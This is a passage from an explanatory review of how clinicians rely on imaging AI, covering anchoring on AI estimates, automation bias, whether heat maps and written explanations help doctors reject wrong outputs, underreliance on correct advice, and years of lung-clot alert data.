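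A wrong number can pull a clinician's estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring, much as a bad starting outline affected doctors' corrections in radiotherapy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while shown an AI estimate. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

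The researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

A *w* of 0 means the expert ignores the AI, and a *w* of 1 means the expert copies it. On average, the experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate. Suppose a sample contains 30% tumour cells, and a pathologist first estimates this correctly, but the AI's estimate is 10%. With *w* at 0.5, the pathologist's final estimate is 20%. One common form of DNA test needs at least 25%, so the pathologist would wrongly reject the sample.

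The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Giving two estimates equal weight is sensible if they are equally reliable, but the tool made substantial errors on about half the images. The experts gave its estimates less weight on those images, though they didn't ignore them.

Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the tool. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38 (7% of all estimates). This 7% isn't comparable with the rates in the mammography experiments, because its denominator includes the images on which the AI was right. Some experts would also have changed their answers on a second look without AI, since estimates of tumour cells vary a lot.

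There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. But with the countdown, the estimates resulting from those changes were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it, and the experts gave the AI more weight. With so few cases, the difference in error is only suggestive. A visible countdown also differs from the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

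More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so clinicians' confidence in an AI-assisted answer is poor evidence that they reached it independently.

### Errors in draft reports

When AI drafts a radiology report, the radiologist has to correct false sentences and add missing findings. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, compared 30 reports that radiologists wrote from simulated AI drafts, some containing planted errors, with 29 they wrote from a normal template. The drafts appeared to speed up the work, and the final reports were about as accurate as those written from the template.

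This is more encouraging than the mammography results, but the study was far too small to settle the question. If serious errors normally occurred in 10% of reports written from a template and 20% of those written from a draft, a study of this size would typically have about three such reports in the first group and six in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pilot study calls for a larger trial with real AI drafts.

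Radiologists may have many errors to correct in real AI drafts. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which clinicians judged that 18.5% of AI reports missed a finding, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' own reports. AI reports may therefore be about as complete as radiologists' reports, but the experiments with missed cancers suggest that omissions are the errors readers are most likely to accept.

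### Reading first and seeing the AI second

Many proposals for reducing overreliance change when or how the clinician sees the AI output. The most obvious is for the clinician to read the image before the software displays anything. The clinician then has to search the whole image without knowing where the software found nothing.

In the Swedish MASAI screening trial, radiologists read each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). The trial's good results show that this procedure can work in a large programme. But the trial compared the whole AI-supported system with standard screening, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done worse if they had seen the marks from the start.

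The extra reading can cancel out the time the AI saves. In the Karolinska study, the average reading took 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it. A radiologist who first read each mammogram unaided would lose that 8-second saving, or about 22 hours over 10,000 mammograms, and would then need more time to look at the marks. The MASAI trial still reduced the workload because most mammograms needed only one radiologist instead of two. The procedure is also hard to combine with triage, because an alert that moves a scan up the queue has already revealed the AI's result. But jurors may judge a radiologist's mistake less harshly after two readings.

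Reading the images first doesn't stop a radiologist from dropping a correct suspicion after seeing the AI's output. A stricter rule would let the AI add findings but not remove them. If the Karolinska radiologists had kept every suspicion from their unaided session, they would have avoided the 57 harmful changes described above. They would also have kept the 111 false suspicions they dropped with AI, so a hospital using this rule would pay for more follow-up tests.

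### Recording the first impression

A hospital could also require the radiologist to enter a provisional answer before seeing the AI output. Sánchez describes "calibrated reliance", in which clinicians form their own hypothesis first and treat the AI output as one more piece of evidence. The proposal is conceptual, and Sánchez notes that nobody has shown it improves patients' outcomes.

The clearest benefit of recording radiologists' answers before they see the AI's output is that the hospital could measure the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues could count 38 harmful and 29 helpful changes only because they had the experts' earlier answers. If a report agrees with a wrong flag and there is no recorded first answer, the hospital can't tell whether the flag misled the radiologist or the radiologist would have made the same mistake anyway. Recording the answer would add only 50 minutes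 per 1,000 scans if each entry took 3 seconds.

A record may also affect the decision itself. Dratsch suggests in RSNA's press release that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists followed slightly more false flags when they believed the AI result would stay on file. The effect may depend on whether clinicians feel accountable for getting the diagnosis right or for disagreeing with the software. A hospital could try to encourage accountability for the diagnosis by reserving the provisional answers for training and quality checks, though it might not be able to keep them out of court.

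### Forcing a pause

Software could make clinicians wait a few seconds before accepting an output, in the hope that they will think more carefully and catch errors they would miss in a quick judgment.

The evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. In the pathology experiment, experts without a countdown made harmful changes just as often as those with one, although the errors of those without one seemed to be smaller. Sánchez argues that many diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge rather than hasty thinking, and reports that attempts to reduce bias alone have had inconsistent results.

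A 10-second pause on each of the 214 flags in the earlier example of 1,000 scans would add about 36 minutes. It would not help catch the 12 missed clots, which are all in unflagged scans. Pausing on all 1,000 scans would add nearly 2 hours and 50 minutes, and the radiologist might just spend that time waiting.

### Training on known failures

Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training for radiologists who use AI, but did not test it. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. General training therefore doesn't remove the problem, but the trial lacked the comparison needed to tell whether training reduces it.

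Training on a particular tool's failures might work better, since it gives the clinician something specific to look for. The Karolinska data contain a possible example. Among mammograms with calcifications, the first reader dropped eight suspicions after seeing the AI result, and five of those women had cancer. Among mammograms with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, the first reader dropped 29, and six of those women had cancer. If more cases confirmed the pattern, the hospital could warn its radiologists not to dismiss suspicious calcifications just because the tool hadn't marked them.

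The order of the training cases probably matters. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw 10 correct suggestions first, and a vendor might demonstrate a product the same way. A hospital could instead include several of the tool's real mistakes in the first session and tell the trainees the correct answers. Inexperienced radiologists might benefit most, since they were the most easily misled. Training adds no time to individual scans, but it takes staff away from reading, and the hospital would have to repeat it when an update changed the tool's weaknesses.

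### Telling readers how often the tool is wrong

Telling clinicians the error rate adds almost nothing to reading time. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that each AI program had an area under the curve above 0.85, meaning it would score an X-ray with cancer higher than one without more than 85% of the time. This was true of the simulated results, but the radiologists still followed many of the wrong results. Because all the radiologists were told this, the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

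An area under the curve is also hard to apply to a single patient. The share of flags that are false and the share of negatives that are wrong would be more useful. To calculate the second, the hospital has to follow up patients the tool didn't flag, which takes much more work than displaying the number.

The two figures may also have opposite effects. Learning that 59% of flags are false, as in the 1,000-scan example, should make a radiologist more careful about accepting them, but knowing that 98.5% of negatives are right could make the same radiologist search unflagged scans less carefully, even though those scans contain all the clots the AI missed.

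Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each output instead of one overall figure, but his experiment didn't test this. Hall describes a version of this idea, a three-zone system for mammograms, which had promising early results. Scores for individual regions help less when the AI misses a cancer. Readers in Taib and colleagues' study could see such scores, but cancers that scored below 10 weren't marked, so readers saw no score that might have led them to doubt the result.

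## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs

A useful explanation would lead clinicians to accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Researchers have to test this by showing clinicians wrong outputs both with and without the explanation, and few have done so. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025 and found a median of 10 participants per study. The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

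| Effect of explanations | Studies | Positive | Mixed | None | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the AI | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust in the AI | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of diagnoses | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resistance to wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, but more trust helps only when the AI is right. A radiologist who trusts a false flag more is less likely to reject it. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding can also be wrong. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's displays.

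Some of the apparent gains in accuracy from explanations came from the AI's answer instead. Ud Din and colleagues count as positive a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The map therefore added 0.8 percentage points, or about seven correct answers out of 875, which could easily be due to chance. Of the changes surgeons made after seeing the maps, 31% were wrong. If every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one, a net gain of seven means the maps changed only about 18 answers.

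The evidence is also of poor quality. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians. The six studies that tested resistance to wrong outputs had 86 participants in total, and both positive results came from one research group. One negative result is hard to interpret because the review describes it in two ways. Ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, which the review calls agreement with deliberately wrong predictions in one place and agreement with predictions in general in another. Following 86% of all predictions could be sensible if most of them were right.

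The findings may conflict partly because researchers obtained their explanations of wrong outputs in different ways. Some drew the explanations by hand, some built a biased model, some altered the AI's answer but used real heat maps, and some used a working model's own mistakes.

### Explanations drawn by hand

In an experiment published in 2024, 220 US doctors each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI assistant. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents, who are still in specialist training. The doctors looked at each X-ray before seeing the AI's advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

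The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see either a box around the region that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease from a different patient. Three radiologists prepared the boxes and chose the example X-rays, so neither kind of explanation came from a real model.

| AI advice | Doctors correct with a box | Doctors correct with an example image |
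|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors did better with the boxes than with the other explanation when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they gave the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, for 429 readings in all. If those readings were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from boxes lowering accuracy on wrong advice by about 11 percentage points to raising it by about 6.

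The experiment can't show whether either explanation was better than none, because every doctor saw one. It also can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the AI caused, since doctors didn't record an answer before seeing the advice.

A box can help when the AI is right because it shows the doctor where to look. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of readings with a box were correct, compared with 46% of those with an example image, which showed what a fracture looks like in another patient but not which rib to examine.

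The doctors also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with a box, and they moved more quickly towards the AI's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". That may be too harsh, because a box can help doctors check the advice faster as well as lead them to skip the check. The timings can't show which happened, but a doctor who saves time by checking a wrong suggestion less carefully gets no benefit from the box.

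*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct test of heat maps, a mammography experiment involving 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. A senior radiologist drew the maps, which coloured the breast green, yellow or red according to how likely cancer was in each region. Some participants also saw numerical scores for features of the case. Ud Din and colleagues report that neither the maps alone nor the maps with scores reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. They excluded the experiment from their main analysis because its explanations didn't come from an AI.

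The heat maps stayed hidden until a radiologist clicked a button. Radiologists who already agreed with a wrong suggestion had little reason to click, so the experiment tested the effect of offering an explanation more than the effect of looking at one. The result is still useful because a hospital display might also hide heat maps by default.

An expert who draws an explanation for a wrong diagnosis will probably choose a region that looks suspicious to other experts, which makes the error harder to spot. Such explanations may still be realistic, because Chapagai and colleagues found that real heat maps for incorrect flags were often as well placed as those for correct ones.

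### Heat maps from a biased model

An explanation is more likely to expose an error if the model relies on something plainly irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment published in JAMA. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in older patients. Heat maps could reveal the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis.

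The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one. The difference of about 2 points could be due to chance. Most participants were generalists who don't interpret X-rays for a living, so radiologists might have noticed more of the misplaced maps. Even so, the result is discouraging, because heat maps were unusually well suited to exposing these errors.

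### Real heat maps beside altered answers

The most favourable result for heat maps comes from the Milan experiment mentioned earlier, in which readers followed wrong advice about a third of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists worked first unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one BI-RADS category.

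The radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding in half of the altered cases, and after giving their own first answer in the other half. The table shows how often they followed the altered recommendation or changed a correct first answer to match it.

| When the radiologist saw the recommendation | Without a heat map | With a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
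| After giving a first answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heat maps seemed to halve the problem. Readers' accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and heat maps, so they hadn't simply begun to reject everything. Reading the images before seeing the AI's output may not be enough protection, because radiologists abandoned correct first answers in about a third of the altered cases.

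One reason to be cautious about the effect of the maps is the way the researchers created the errors. Suppose the network rates a mammogram as category 4, suspicious enough for a biopsy, because of a mass with a spiky edge, and the researchers change the rating to category 3, probably harmless. If they left the heat map unchanged, it would still show a strong bright patch on the mass that led the network to category 4. A radiologist who saw the patch might reasonably distrust the milder rating.

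In that case, the map would have carried information from the correct answer. With a real tool, a wrong recommendation would normally come with a map that supports it. The researchers could have avoided the problem by calculating each map for the altered category, since Grad-CAM can produce a map for any category the network scores. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report whether they did. If they didn't, the experiment might show that radiologists can spot a contradiction between a map and a label, not that they can spot a real AI error from its map.

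The other reason is that the session with heat maps always came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and spent one session with an AI that was often wrong. They may have become better at the task or more suspicious of the AI. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with boxes had the same weakness. A better design would give half the radiologists the heat maps in the second session and the other half in the third.

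The effect also appears smaller after statistical adjustment than in the raw percentages. Heat maps multiplied the adjusted odds of following wrong advice by 0.56, which would reduce the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, compared with the raw figure of 17.8%. The adjusted effect is still worthwhile if it is real, but AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers regard the experiment as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often bias occurs in screening.

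### A working model's own mistakes

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chest X-rays and used its real mistakes and the explanations it produced for them, rather than altered answers and hand-drawn maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, the finding with a Grad-CAM map, the finding with a written reason, and the finding with both.

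The researchers chose the X-rays so that 70% of the AI's findings were right. Participants rated each finding as absent, possibly present or definitely present. The same network made all the predictions, though participants thought they were using four different AI systems. The displays appeared in random order, so the differences between them can't be due to practice.

The model generated its written explanation after selecting a finding, and based it on both that finding and the image. It therefore produced a justification even when the finding was wrong. Participants accepted more of these errors when they saw only the written explanation. Their accuracy on wrong findings was 6.2 percentage points lower than with a heat map alone and 7.3 points lower than with both together.

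Across all the X-rays, whether the AI was right or wrong, participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. The written reasons made participants agree with the AI slightly more often, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. This improved their accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong.

#### When an accurate explanation misleads

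Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is different from faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then divided the cases by whether the AI was right and whether the explanation's rating was in the lower or upper half.

| | Explanation mostly inaccurate | Explanation mostly accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | The poor explanation may reveal the mistake | The good explanation may make the mistake convincing |
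| AI is right | The poor explanation may cast doubt on a right answer | The good explanation may support the right answer |

When the AI was wrong but radiologists rated its explanation highly, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI if they saw a written explanation than if they saw none. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs. A doctor who checked the explanation against the X-ray would have found much of it correct and might have accepted the diagnosis as well.

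Making explanations more accurate should help doctors accept correct outputs, but it could also make wrong outputs harder to reject. Ideally, an explanation would look sound when the AI is right and obviously flawed when it is wrong. Developers can't easily arrange this, because a model that could reliably detect its wrong answers could correct them instead.

Combining a map with a written reason worked best when correct findings came with good explanations and wrong findings with poor ones. Participants were then 6.3 percentage points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. Perhaps the map let them check the text. If the text describes a hazy patch in the right lung but the map highlights the left, at least one is unreliable.

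But a doctor can't choose to see only those cases. When the explanation was good but the AI was wrong, or the reverse, the combined display seemed to lower accuracy by 3.9 points compared with no explanation (p = 0.06), and heat maps alone lowered it by 4.9 points. The combined display is therefore safer than text alone, but the experiment doesn't show that it is safer overall than no explanation.

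Participants also took longer with the combined display, averaging 43.1 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds with the finding alone. Over 1,000 X-rays, that would add almost two hours.

#### What participants preferred

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety. On average, they ranked written reasons first and heat maps last, slightly below no explanation. They also believed that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written reasons, although both made the same predictions. Wagner and Schlippe's participants had similar preferences. A vendor who chose a display based on doctors' preferences could therefore choose the one that leads them to accept the most errors.

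Specialist radiologists might respond differently from the people in this experiment, because they are better able to notice when a sentence doesn't match the X-ray and may need the explanation less. Results from a 2024 language model are also weak evidence about newer ones. Current models write more fluently, which could make wrong reasons more persuasive, but they may also make fewer mistakes.

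### Adding more detail

In 2025, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak tested whether fuller explanations reveal errors that simple ones don't, in a study of 28 clinicians using an AI tool for breast cancer. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the study began with simple displays and gradually added detail, including confidence scores, maps of the tumour's location, and finally more elaborate maps with confidence scores.

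The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed displays than with the simplest one, and found them harder to understand. Their trust in the AI didn't change. Ud Din and colleagues consider this one of the more reliable studies in their review, but 28 clinicians are too few to show which detail made the displays less accurate to use and harder to understand. Three elements that are each useful alone may take too much attention when shown together.

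In a smaller study, six clinicians saw scores for named image features and examples of typical images. These explanations made them more confident whether the AI was right or wrong. Named features should be easier to dispute than a heat map, but only if the clinician checks them. A clinician who reads a list of familiar features without comparing them with the image may take the list as further evidence for the diagnosis.

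Results from prostate MRI are a little more encouraging for explanations based on named features. Ten radiologists rated heat maps of suspected lesions poorly, mostly because the maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that the maps didn't help them detect more lesions. In a separate study, seven radiologists who could explore feature-based explanations scored lesions more accurately. The studies used different designs, and none tested whether the radiologists rejected wrong outputs.

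Clinicians may also fail to look at an explanation when they most need it. An eye-tracking experiment found that doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Doctors don't know beforehand which advice is unsafe, so an explanation can prompt closer scrutiny only if something about the case or the display first makes them suspicious.

### Examples and evidence against the diagnosis

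Both positive results in the safety row of the opening table came from Cabitza's research group, which designed its displays to make clinicians compare possibilities. In one study, 10 clinicians saw explanations for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a single AI answer, and their trust in the AI better matched whether it was right.

Unlike Grad-CAM, this approach shows evidence against a finding, such as blood vessels that continue beyond a skin fold on a normal lung. It would help only if the software could find that evidence, which it might not do when it has badly misread the image.

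One research group tested coloured heat maps on 16 orthopaedic doctors and found no improvement in accuracy over the AI's prediction alone. In the group's other study, Ud Din and colleagues showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead, and made the AI's help less immediate so that clinicians would have to think before answering. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists gaining most, and they report no sign of complacency.

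Other experiments cast doubt on the review's tentative conclusion that examples work and heat maps don't. Example images did no better than boxes at protecting the 220 US doctors from wrong advice. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, confirmed examples also made no difference to doctors given a wrong diagnosis.

The choice of examples may explain the difference. If the AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and displays a typical case of pneumonia, the doctor is likely to look for similarities. If it also displays a case of heart failure that looks much the same, the doctor has to consider which diagnosis fits better. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of display directly.

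Ud Din and colleagues give most weight to counterfactual images, a different kind of example. In a randomised experiment with 118 participants, counterfactuals led to more trust and satisfaction than two kinds of attribution map. The experiment was larger and more careful than most, but its participants weren't medical experts. People who can't judge a chest X-ray may like an explanation for reasons that wouldn't persuade a radiologist, and their satisfaction doesn't show that they would reject a wrong diagnosis.

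### Whether experience changes the effect

In the Milan experiment, as in the one by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often than inexperienced ones. When the advice appeared before they decided, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases without heat maps and 20.0% with them. For the most experienced, the rates were 30.0% and about 17%.

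The least experienced readers seemed to gain most from the maps. But each experience group contained only two radiologists, so one unusually cautious person could have changed the result. The maps also always came last, and inexperienced readers had more room to improve through practice, so practice may explain some of their gain.

In the experiment with 220 doctors, the effect of experience depended on the AI's reported confidence. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the reported confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence sway non-specialists, while specialists are sceptical of low-confidence advice supported only by an example. A display that works well in a radiology department may therefore have a different effect in an emergency department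 or a family doctor's clinic.

### Why the results conflict

The table compares the experiments by how the researchers obtained an explanation for a wrong output.

| Source of the explanation | Participants | Effect on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists prepared it | 220 doctors | Boxes and example images gave similar results, with no comparison to no explanation |
| A radiologist drew it | 92 radiologists | No reduction in overreliance |
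| A deliberately biased model | 457 clinicians | A small improvement that could be due to chance |
| A real model, with its answer altered | 6 radiologists | About half as many wrong recommendations followed |
| A real model's own mistakes | 85 doctors and students | More errors accepted with text alone than with a map, or with text and a map |

The largest benefit came from the smallest experiment, which was also the one where the heat map may have contradicted the AI's answer. This fits the idea that explanations help clinicians reject an output when the explanation and the output visibly disagree. Such disagreement is probably uncommon when a real model makes a confident mistake. The pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their images, participants and displays.

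The evidence is stronger against relying on written reasons alone. Kayser and colleagues used real errors, varied the order of the displays and had enough participants to detect a moderate effect. Their result is also plausible given how the model wrote its reasons. But the study tested only one model, and its readers weren't radiologists, so another team should repeat it with specialists before anyone treats the size of the effect as settled.

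Most of the other comparisons are too small to distinguish a useful explanation from a useless one. Suppose clinicians accept 36% of wrong outputs without an explanation, and a hospital wants to know whether a new display reduces this to 26%. A study would need about 330 readings of wrong outputs with the display and another 330 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same clinicians read many cases, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The Milan experiment had 180 readings in each comparison, enough to detect a halving of the acceptance rate but not a smaller improvement.

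A study would need fewer clinicians if each saw more wrong outputs, but they would also come to expect errors. With two wrong outputs each, as in the experiment with 220 doctors, a study would need about 165 clinicians per group. With 10 each, it would need only 33, but if a realistic tool is wrong in 5% of cases, every clinician would have to read 200 images to see 10 errors at that rate. To avoid such large studies, researchers have mostly used few clinicians or many errors.

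## Rejecting correct findings, and what happens in hospitals

Most experiments on clinicians and imaging AI have tested whether clinicians accept wrong outputs. But clinicians may lose more accuracy overall by rejecting correct outputs, because a good tool produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones.

Suppose an AI system answers yes or no on 1,000 scans and is right 900 times. A radiologist who accepts every answer is also right 900 times. A sceptical colleague corrects 60 of the AI's 100 errors, a higher share than readers managed in most of the experiments above, but also overturns 90 of its correct answers. The sceptic ends with 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 correct answers, 30 fewer than the first radiologist.

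The sceptic isn't rejecting at random, since they reject 60% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. But there are nine times as many right answers, so 90 of the sceptic's 150 rejections are mistakes. With *a* for the AI's accuracy, *w* for the share of wrong answers the clinician rejects and *c* for the share of right answers the clinician rejects, rejection raises accuracy only if:

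(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *c*

When a tool is 90% accurate, a radiologist who rejects 60% of its wrong answers must reject fewer than 6.7% of its right ones to be correct more often than by accepting every answer. If the tool improved to 95% and the sceptic kept rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would correct 30 errors and introduce 95 in 1,000 cases. They would be right 885 times, 65 fewer than by accepting everything. Radiologists therefore need to reject less as a tool improves.

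This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the sceptic's 60 corrections were all clots that the AI had missed, and the 90 mistakes were all false alarms, a hospital that considered a missed clot more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the sceptic. The sceptic may also do better with the AI than without it. A sceptic who would get 850 right unaided gets 20 more right with the AI, though they could have gained 50.

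### Underreliance on head CT scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) compared rejecting correct AI answers with accepting wrong ones in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 participants from 10 countries whether each of 50 head CT scans showed bleeding inside the skull. Each participant judged every scan three times, in separate sessions and random order: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan.

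*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other doctors and medical trainees), according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, a summary by a doctor (Yesil, 2026). The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Underreliance lowered accuracy more than overreliance did, and it tended to occur when participants were very uncertain. They second-guessed correct advice on difficult scans and missed subtle bleeds.

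This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. The advice was right 80% of the time, so participants had 40 chances to reject right advice and only 10 to accept wrong advice. A doctor who rejected 10% of the right advice would make four errors, and one who accepted 35% of the wrong advice would make three or four. Underreliance can therefore cause as many errors as overreliance, even when wrong advice is much more likely than right advice to lead to a mistake.

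A doctor who dismisses a correct AI flag and misses a bleed would probably have missed it without the AI too, so underreliance mostly means losing the tool's benefit. Overreliance can leave patients worse off than if the hospital had no tool, because a doctor who trusts a wrong "no bleed" result may miss a bleed they would otherwise have caught.

Annotations reduced underreliance and made participants more accurate and more confident, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28) compared with no AI. For a doctor who would be right 80% of the time unaided, that would raise accuracy to 88%. The figure combines the effects of the annotations and the correct advice, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added. It also excludes the 10 cases with wrong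 advice, where convincing annotations could have done harm.

The reduction in underreliance is plausible, because boxes also helped the 220 US doctors when the AI was right. But correct annotated advice saved only about 1.8 seconds per scan compared with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The participants' average age was 28.5, so few of them can have had long careers, and experienced radiologists might respond differently.

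### How much weight radiologists give the AI

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues helps explain why clinicians reject right advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), three economists, describe its analysis in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice). Agarwal and colleagues modelled how AI advice changed the radiologists' estimates of the probability of disease. In simplified form, the model is:

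new odds = old odds × *L*ᵈ

Here *L* is how many times more common the AI's result is in patients with the disease than in those without it, and *d* is the weight the radiologist gives that result. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, *d* is 1. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than that relative to their own opinion, a tendency Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

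Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia (odds of 0.25), and the AI reports pneumonia with an *L* of 9. Bayes' rule raises the odds to 2.25 (a 69% chance). If *d* is only 0.5, the odds rise to 0.75 (a 43% chance), and a radiologist who reports pneumonia only when its chance is above 50% would reject the flag.

The same radiologist can also follow a wrong flag. If they initially put the probability of pneumonia at 30% in a healthy patient, the same AI result with the same low weight raises their estimate to 56%, and they report pneumonia. Someone who gives the AI too little weight on average can still accept wrong outputs, especially when unsure, so automation neglect and overreliance can occur in the same person.

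The best-fitting version of the model assumed that radiologists make a second mistake: they treat the AI's result as independent of their own reading, even though both are based on the same image. If the AI has responded to a hazy patch that already made the radiologist suspicious, its result adds less information than *L* implies. This mistake leads radiologists to give the AI too much weight, which partly offsets the neglect.

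An experiment by Kovach and colleagues gives a reason to be cautious about Agarwal and colleagues' model. It asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". Their estimates moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation on average, and moved most when it contradicted a confident opinion. Two other models predicted these changes better than the kind Agarwal and colleagues used. The neglect they estimated may therefore depend partly on the choice of model, although guessing ages has little in common with reading X-rays.

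The Karolinska radiologists seemed to do the opposite, because nearly all the readings they changed from suspicious to normal were ones they had been unsure about. Both results could be right, because a confident person can shift their opinion further than an unsure person and still be less likely to change their answer.

### Five years of lung-clot alerts

In hospitals, patients depend on the result, and clinicians have years to get to know a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have AI results for 53,880 of their 117,063 scans, and most of the others date from before the hospitals installed the lung-clot tool. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers:

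| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 4,810 | 940 |
| AI flagged nothing | 850 | 47,290 |

Radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's flags and just under 2% of its negatives. When the rates are averaged across radiologists instead of scans, they agreed with 84% of flags and 97% of negatives. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negatives more readily. But a radiologist who was never wrong would show a similar gap, because negatives are usually right when few patients have the disease. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, 41% of flags and 98.5% of negatives were correct.

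#### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the flags were more reliable than they first thought, or may have stopped checking them properly. They add that fear of liability may also have encouraged radiologists to accept the flags.

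The data don't show which of these explanations is correct because the only recorded diagnosis is the radiologist's own. The table shows two invented departments that each receive 1,000 flags a year, rejecting 300 in the first year and 120 in the second.

| | Department that learns | Department that stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| False flags each year | 130 | 300 |
| Year 1 rejections | 120 false flags, 180 true | 290 false flags, 10 true |
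| Year 2 rejections | 115 false flags, 5 true | 115 false flags, 5 true |
| Wrong decisions in year 1 | 190 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions in year 2 | 20 | 190 |

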